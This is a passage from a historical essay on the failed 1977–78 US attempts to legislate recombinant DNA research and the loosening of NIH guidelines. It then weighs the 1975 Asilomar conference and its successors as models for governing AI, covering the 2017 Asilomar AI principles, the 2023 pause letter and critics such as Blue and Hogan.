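Congress tried again with a much milder bill. Burke Zimmerman, a staff member of the House health subcommittee, argued in his memo *The Recombinant DNA Act* that amendments on minute points of procedure had stalled the 1977 bills. He also blamed scientists who misunderstood administrative law. He pointed out that the subcommittees, the White House, the NIH and most scientists had always agreed on the substance, which was that the NIH's safety standards should apply to everyone.

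The new bill would have done that for two years. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare could have inspected laboratories, suspended grants, sought injunctions and imposed civil fines of $5,000, a tenth of Ottinger's maximum. Fredrickson called the bill "the most promising solution yet proposed". It would also have created a commission, with no power to regulate, to study the long-term uses of genetic manipulation. Only this part of the bill addressed what Signer and Beckwith had wanted to discuss at the forum.

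Preemption was again the main obstacle. Under the House bill, a city could keep a stricter rule only if the rule was necessary to protect health or the environment. Harvard, which had been subject to the Cambridge moratorium, lobbied hard for such a clause. Some of its researchers believed the delay had kept them from making a discovery before a University of California team did in the spring of 1977. The discovery probably involved the insulin gene, which the California team had first copied in violation of the rules.

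Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. When an amendment weakened the preemption clause in an earlier draft, Harvard withdrew its support, and the committee's chairman, Harley Staggers, asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a replacement. Staff members found procedural errors in the lobbyist's version and used another text, which restored strong preemption.

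Staggers's committee approved the bill in March 1978. Chira reported in The Harvard Crimson article *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill* that Staggers put the clause to a voice vote and did not act on a member's request for a roll call. An aide to an opponent called the proceeding a "charade" but conceded that Staggers had enough absent members' votes to win anyway.

In the Senate, Kennedy's new bill contained no preemption clause, and aides interviewed that June for Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* doubted it could pass without one. The White House had at first opposed preemption too. One of its officials said Cambridge had found "a liveable compromise" and that the administration would hate to override it. Kennedy seemed to be losing interest. He and Senator Adlai Stevenson III asked the health department to use its existing powers over communicable disease instead, but the department's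 lawyers advised that this might exceed its authority, and no bill became law.

McElheny says the legislation died in a House committee, partly because the chairmen of the committee and its subcommittee disliked each other. This account fits the bills that stalled in 1977 better than the 1978 bill, which the committee approved.

### Looser guidelines

Meanwhile, the RAC had begun revising the NIH guidelines in January 1977, only six months after they appeared, and it published a proposal that September. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, said the NIH was weakening the guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever" and had no programme to measure the risks. He overstated this, since the NIH had planned a direct experiment on the risks, which a court allowed to go ahead in March 1978 after an opponent sued to stop it. But King was right that much of the case for loosening the guidelines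 rested on expert judgement and on the fact that nobody had been hurt. In February 1978, Berg drafted a letter noting that more than 250 studies had shown "no indication of harm". This was reassuring about ordinary experiments but provided little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

The new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and included a procedure for further changes, which the 1976 version had lacked. In return, the critics got part of what they had asked Congress for. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, took over appointments to the RAC and added more nonscientists. Its new chairman was Ray Thornton, the former congressman who had presided over the hearing where Lappé spoke. Califano also told other agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, to use their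 existing powers to extend the guidelines to private companies.

Restrictions fell away quickly after that. In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of precaution. Some of the Asilomar organisers then wanted to abolish the RAC and make the rules voluntary. Distillations says the guidelines did become nonmandatory in 1981. LeRoy Walters, who served on the RAC and is the better witness, gives a different account in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He writes that Fredrickson and Thornton loosened the rules further but kept the committee, and that by about 1982 local institutions mostly handled the little oversight that remained.

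### Why the law failed

Supporters of a federal law could not get one through Congress because its members disagreed about whether Washington or the cities should have the final say. Many of the scientists involved say instead that nobody needed a law because the hazards turned out to be smaller than they had feared. There is much truth in this. No epidemic has come out of a recombinant DNA laboratory, and the specialists' arguments about K-12 gave legislators reason to worry less. But this explanation does not fit the timing, since the NIH director and the House subcommittee's leaders were still endorsing a law early in 1978, months after Falmouth.

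Susan Wright, a historian of science, puts more weight on power. The chapter on Congress in *Molecular Politics* (Wright, 1994) is called "Derailing Legislation", and one of its sections treats biomedical research as an "affected industry", like any other business facing regulation. Wright argues that scientists were still uncertain about the hazards throughout these years, so the science alone could not determine policy. In her account, Asilomar had already narrowed the question to a technical one for biologists to answer, and leading researchers and industry had an interest in keeping it that way.

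The record of 1977 and 1978 supports much of Wright's explanation, especially the part about organised scientists and universities. Evidence of industry's role is thinner, though commercial motives were certainly present. G. Willard Fornell, a university patent administrator, wrote to the health department's patent counsel in August 1977 that he would rather see the department in charge than Kennedy's commission, because the department would properly treat "the proprietary aspects of our programs". He also offered to do "our lobbying bit" (Fornell, 1977, *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*). Harvard, however, spent months working for a federal law, provided that it overrode Cambridge's. This weakens Wright's explanation, because it shows that the universities were not simply trying to kill legislation.

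Wright compares the United States with Britain, where trade unions represented laboratory workers on the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. Science for the People had complained that these workers were left out in the United States. Wright argues that the unions' presence made British policy different between 1976 and 1978. After that, pressure for deregulation and concern about international competitiveness overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' policies converged. This suggests that a committee's membership can affect policy, at least for a while. The comparison cannot settle why the rules loosened, because officials in both countries were receiving the same reassuring evidence and facing the same commercial pressure at the same time.

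Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge review board, published an earlier history, *Genetic Alchemy*, in 1982. He called it a "social history" of the controversy, and it goes back to Mertz's growing doubts about her experiment at Stanford. Bernard Davis, who had defended the research at the forum, reviewed the book for *Nature* in *Along the road to Asilomar* (Davis, 1983) and later reprinted the review in his essay collection *Storm Over Biology* (Davis, 1986). In the collection's preface, he accepted that social and economic forces influence the course of science, but complained that an "excessive emphasis on social factors" had made it fashionable to doubt that science could be objective.

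That complaint doesn't refute most of Wright's argument. Even if the Falmouth specialists were objective about K-12, one can still ask why their answer should have settled who made the rules, or whether anyone should alter human genes.

### Rifkin goes to court

Rifkin stayed with the subject after Congress dropped it. Reason's *Fear and Loathing of Biotech's Bright Future* calls him the "most fervent and prominent opponent" of the new industry, working from a tiny suite of offices in Washington. By the 1980s he relied mainly on lawsuits under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to examine whether their actions will significantly affect the environment.

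Friends of the Earth had sued under the same law in 1977, asking a court to stop all recombinant DNA research. In the separate suit over the NIH's risk experiment, the judge refused an injunction, finding that the agency had "taken a hard look" at the consequences. The 1978 House bill would have exempted changes to the safety rules from this law, but only for the bill's two-year term.

Rifkin found a better target in bacteria that researchers planned to release. Scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, had altered a common plant bacterium so that it no longer helped frost form on leaves, and the NIH had approved a test on a potato field. Rifkin's new organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued with several allies in 1983. The next year, a federal judge halted the experiment and barred the NIH from approving similar ones. In 1985 the appeals court lifted the wider ban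 but upheld the order against the Berkeley test until the NIH had properly assessed its environmental effects. The judges did not decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. Researchers sprayed them on Californian fields in 1987.

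## The episode in arguments about who should govern AI

People who argue over how to govern AI often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference but seldom mention the 1977 Academy forum. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names Rifkin only in endnotes, which quote a line about his call for a national referendum on the research. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) criticises how AI organisations have used Asilomar but does not discuss the forum. Distillations prints a photograph of the protesters' banner without describing the protest. The debate is therefore mostly about how scientists made their rules, and much less about what happened when other people objected.

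### Grace's case study

Grace wanted to know whether anyone had succeeded at a task as unpromising as preparing for the dangers of advanced AI. With help from Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Grace listed six features that made this task look difficult. The danger was new and hard to predict, and few eminent scientists worried about it. The proposed remedies would mostly be useless if the danger never appeared. Nobody could safely learn by trial and error, and the work had to start at least fifteen years in advance.

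Asilomar shared most of these features, but Grace found two differences. Its organisers were among the best biologists of their generation, whereas in 2015 AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. They were also worried about experiments that people wanted to do straight away, rather than a risk decades off. The first difference has since faded. Blue and Hogan note that in 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most eminent researchers, joined Sam Altman of OpenAI in backing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

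It is hard to say whether Asilomar worked, because the danger turned out to be slight. Grace reports that the Harvard geneticist George Church and colleagues later retested the kind of weakened bacteria that biological containment relied on. The bacteria were supposed to die outside the laboratory because they could not make certain nutrients. But they survived on the contents of ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open, and they could easily have met such cells in a gut or a sewer. The safeguard was weaker than its designers believed, and this weakness did no harm only because the organisms were not dangerous.

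Grace also collected evidence that scientists misjudged the risks of their own work. Berg was struck by how often they admitted the risks of other people's experiments but not those of their own. Pollack, who had made the first telephone call to Berg, said, "A shade comes over your eyes when the problems affect your own work." He did not use the technique and thought this had made it easier for him to worry.

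### The Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on AI at the same Californian centre. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the participants agreed on a set of principles. The organisers condensed existing reports into a draft list and surveyed the attendees before the conference. Small groups then rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several versions of one, and a final survey measured support for each version. At least 90 percent of the participants backed each of 23 principles. One was to design highly autonomous systems so that their goals align with human values, and another was to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

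The AI principles had wide support, but people who signed them could still have opposite priorities. One principle advised against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but disliked the hint that superhuman AI might arrive soon, which Weld thought distracted people from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the same sentence as a reason to prepare for AI that becomes as capable as possible. The Asilomar statement of 1975 was more specific, and listed which biology experiments needed an air lock.

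Blue and Hogan wrongly say that "over 1000 participants" attended. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives 146, and IIIM, an AI research institute whose director was there, gives 150. Blue and Hogan also say that the Future of Life Institute put all the talks online, but Conn (2017) says on the institute's own event page, *Beneficial AI 2017*, that it posted videos and slides only with approval. Both corrections help their argument, since the meeting was smaller and more private than they thought.

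### The case against the model

Blue and Hogan charge that the 2017 process promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral priority. They also say it gave the public no chance to shape the agenda and strengthened industry's control over AI governance.

The second charge is well supported. The institute chose whom to invite, and Blue and Hogan list prominent critics of the industry who were not there, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini. These researchers had studied harms that AI systems were already causing, such as discrimination. In 1975, recombinant DNA had not yet hurt anyone, so Asilomar had no victims or specialists in existing harms to leave out.

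The charge about industry is weaker, because in March 2023 the institute published an open letter requesting something few companies would want. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Executives did attend, however, and the principles were voluntary. Blue and Hogan reply that the letter still left laboratories and experts to write the safety rules, while society got "a chance to adapt". The institute has since moved further from the companies. In February 2026 its president, Max Tegmark, said that people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to act.

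Some of the best support for the critics comes from a meeting that Capron organised in 2000. Twenty-five years earlier, he had told the scientists at Asilomar that they were not competent to weigh risks against benefits. Many of the Asilomar organisers attended the 2000 meeting, and according to Blue and Hogan, the participants agreed that the old model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had polarised, assurances about containment had not settled the public's objections to genetically modified food, and commercial interests had made scientists less credible as judges of their own work.

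Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary brought broader criticism. In the abstract of *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that scientific self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while but has ended by producing "reactive distrust". Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, made a similar argument that February in a conference session subtitled "Who is in the room when we talk about AI?" According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025), she said that Asilomar taught scientists to treat public controversies as gaps in technical knowledge, which left them unprepared for disputes about who would own modified crops and what would happen to small farmers. The school's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) adds that some governments outside the West responded with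 bans and moratoria. The abstract and both summaries refer to Asilomar, not the forum.

It is hard to show that one conference caused decades of distrust, since people had many other reasons to dislike agricultural companies. The events of 1976 and 1977 are relevant to the claim, though neither Hurlbut's abstract nor the summaries use them. The public did react after the conference, when scientists had already set the terms of the discussion. But in Cambridge the distrust eased once nine residents had examined the evidence for themselves, and they approved most of what the scientists wanted. This supports Parthasarathy's call for wider participation and suggests that the damage was not permanent.

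### What the defenders say

Berg wrote in 2004 that the scientists had "gained the public's trust" because the people with the most to gain from the research were the ones who drew attention to its risks. He was less positive in 1977, when he told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations. Baltimore, whose view has been steadier, told the magazine that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did", which may be true but can't be checked.

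A better argument for expert initiative is that outsiders cannot object to something they have not heard of. Mertz and Pollack worried about tumour genes in gut bacteria years before any mayor or senator did. The people building AI systems are likewise often the first to see what their systems can do, and a rule that discouraged them from speaking until a public body convened would make everyone less safe.

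This argument justifies scientists in warning of risks and proposing precautions, but not in making the final decision. Neither Berg nor Baltimore claimed that it gave scientists that authority on every kind of question. Both told Grace that Asilomar succeeded because it kept to scientific matters, and that the same approach could not work for embryonic stem cells, where people disagreed about religion and ethics. Baltimore said the organisers had felt unqualified to answer moral questions for everyone else. Anyone who cites Asilomar as a model for AI therefore has to show that the dispute over AI is mainly scientific.

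Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, was the lead organiser of the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, he says some people remember the original conference as a model of responsibility, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elitist exercise. Campos told Distillations that he saw reflections of the DNA controversy in today's struggle with AI. He wanted to recover the feeling of a time when experts disagreed and were still changing their minds, which is an argument more for candour among experts than for leaving them in charge.

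Campos and his colleagues invited a much more varied group to the 2025 meeting than Berg had in 1975. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) counts 300 people from 25 countries, including artists, social scientists and members of Indigenous organisations, and AI was one of the themes. The meeting's 27 published "entreaties" each needed the support of only 10 percent of the participants. The blog points out that the scientists in 1975 promised to restrain themselves, and the NIH could turn their promise into rules, whereas an entreaty asks somebody else to act and so gives a regulator no promise to enforce. It also argues that the public was still mostly an audience.

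A wider guest list may have made agreement harder, but the 2025 meeting also covered several subjects and had no moratorium to end. In 1975 biologists could not resume their experiments until they agreed on something. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan biologist, gives another reason in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), which is that few enough people did this work in 1975 to keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he has come to think that researchers should not be the only ones with a say.

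### Who can withhold the money

The 1976 guidelines had force because one agency paid for most of the research. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH supplied "upward of 90%" of the money, and private funders such as the American Cancer Society followed its lead. The San Francisco laboratory's unreported breach showed that the agency's power had limits.

No public agency has comparable power over the leading AI companies, which raise their own money. A government can refuse to buy a company's products, and investors can stop funding it, but neither has a duty to protect the public from the research.

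The behaviour of drug companies in the 1970s complicates this contrast. The guidelines did not bind them, yet Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that they complied, and Berg thought they did so more faithfully than universities. Nobody had the power to inspect every company, so the evidence is largely the word of two men who were proud of the system. Berg thought companies complied because they had laboratories in the middle of towns, and neighbours would have picketed them and closed them down if they had flouted the rules. Grace does not connect this with the events of 1977, but the Cambridge ordinance had just made such a threat believable. If Berg was right, the unruly public that scientists complained about was helping to enforce their guidelines.

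People who live near a data centre have no special reason to know what is running inside it, and much of the harm from AI could fall on people far away. Local pressure is therefore a poorer substitute for a funder's power with AI than it was with recombinant DNA.

### Whether experience makes the danger look smaller

Experience with recombinant DNA was reassuring, and the NIH could relax its rules because it learned more each year about the same few bacterial strains.

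AI gives people less of this reassurance. Developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, so a good record with one model is only modest evidence about the next. And no one can say that AI has harmed nobody, as biologists could say of recombinant DNA in 1977. Blue and Hogan cite research on surveillance, discrimination and worsening inequality. They treat the danger from superhuman systems as speculation that diverts attention from these harms. But AI's rapid progress since they wrote has made the two concerns harder to separate, because more capable systems make surveillance more effective and a loss of control more plausible.

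Researchers can test for some AI hazards by giving a model a dangerous task and watching what it does, much as the NIH planned to test altered bacteria directly. Rare, enormous accidents are a harder problem. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If the organism causes stomach aches, the precautions halve the harm, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. A safety rule that would have been sensible for E. coli K-12 could be nearly useless for a technology that really could cause a catastrophe.

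The Future of Life Institute has become more alarmed over time. It issued voluntary principles in 2017 and the pause letter in 2023, and in September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The letter has drawn 31,810 signatures, compared with 5,720 for the principles. The institute's growing alarm does not show that the danger has grown, but it contrasts with biology, where Berg was already calling the precautions excessive three years after his moratorium letter.

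### Whether companies are already in charge

Berg thought the Asilomar approach would stop working once corporate scientists dominated the research. In a 2008 article for *Nature*, he urged publicly funded scientists to "find common cause with the wider public" about regulation as early as possible, and warned that after that point "it will simply be too late". Grace quotes the article, as do Blue and Hogan.

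By that standard, it was probably too late for AI in 2017. According to IIIM, attendees at that year's conference included Elon Musk of Tesla, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* similarly contrasts the university scientists of 1975 with today's AI developers, most of whom work for private companies. It also notes that OpenAI withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. The pause letter met the same competitive pressure, and Musk, who had signed it, went on to start an AI company.

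Companies were involved in recombinant DNA too, and Eli Lilly sent someone to Asilomar. But Berg told Grace that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technique, and his department at Stanford ran a programme to teach them. University scientists could set the standard because companies had to learn from them. In AI, by contrast, companies have the most advanced systems, and outside researchers often depend on them for access.

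Berg also believed that money had ended the campaign to restrict recombinant DNA. He said the mood changed completely with the founding of Genentech and its first sale of shares. The dates do not fit this account well, because Boyer co-founded the company in 1976, before the main bills, and its shares went on sale in October 1980, two years after the last serious attempt at a law had failed. The share sale therefore cannot have helped to defeat the bills, though commercial hopes may have.

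Berg's warning is an argument against relying on voluntary principles, though it can be misread as despair. If companies dominate a field, it may be too late for scientists to govern it by agreement among themselves, but a legislature can still pass a law. Critics such as Blue and Hogan can use the warning as readily as Berg's admirers.

### Disputing the risk or the right to decide

At the forum, Sinsheimer feared what altered organisms might do, while Signer thought biologists should not have the technique even if the laboratories were safe. People who object to AI development are similarly divided, though none of the authors discussed here makes the comparison. The pause letter's signatories wanted time to develop safety protocols, so their objection was mainly about risk. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues criticized the letter within days, saying that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated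 what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them.

AI's critics are more divided than the biologists' critics were. In 1977, people with different worries could unite behind a halt to the research. Gebru and her colleagues, by contrast, thought that the people asking for a pause on AI were making the problem worse by misdescribing it. Promising more safety tests would satisfy neither group, but an AI company can cite their disagreement as a reason to carry on.

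The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence responds to both objections. It calls for a prohibition until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The first condition would have suited Sinsheimer. The second would let the public block the work even if scientists showed it was safe, which is close to what Capron wanted in 1975. Signer might also have accepted the second condition if the public used it to block the work.

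The statement does not specify how to establish that the public had agreed. An opinion poll would be quick, but most people answering it would know less about AI than Krassik knew about the NIH guidelines after several days of listening. A citizens' review board, which is slower, worked for Cambridge, where one city was deciding about two universities, but nobody in 1977 found a way to do it nationally.
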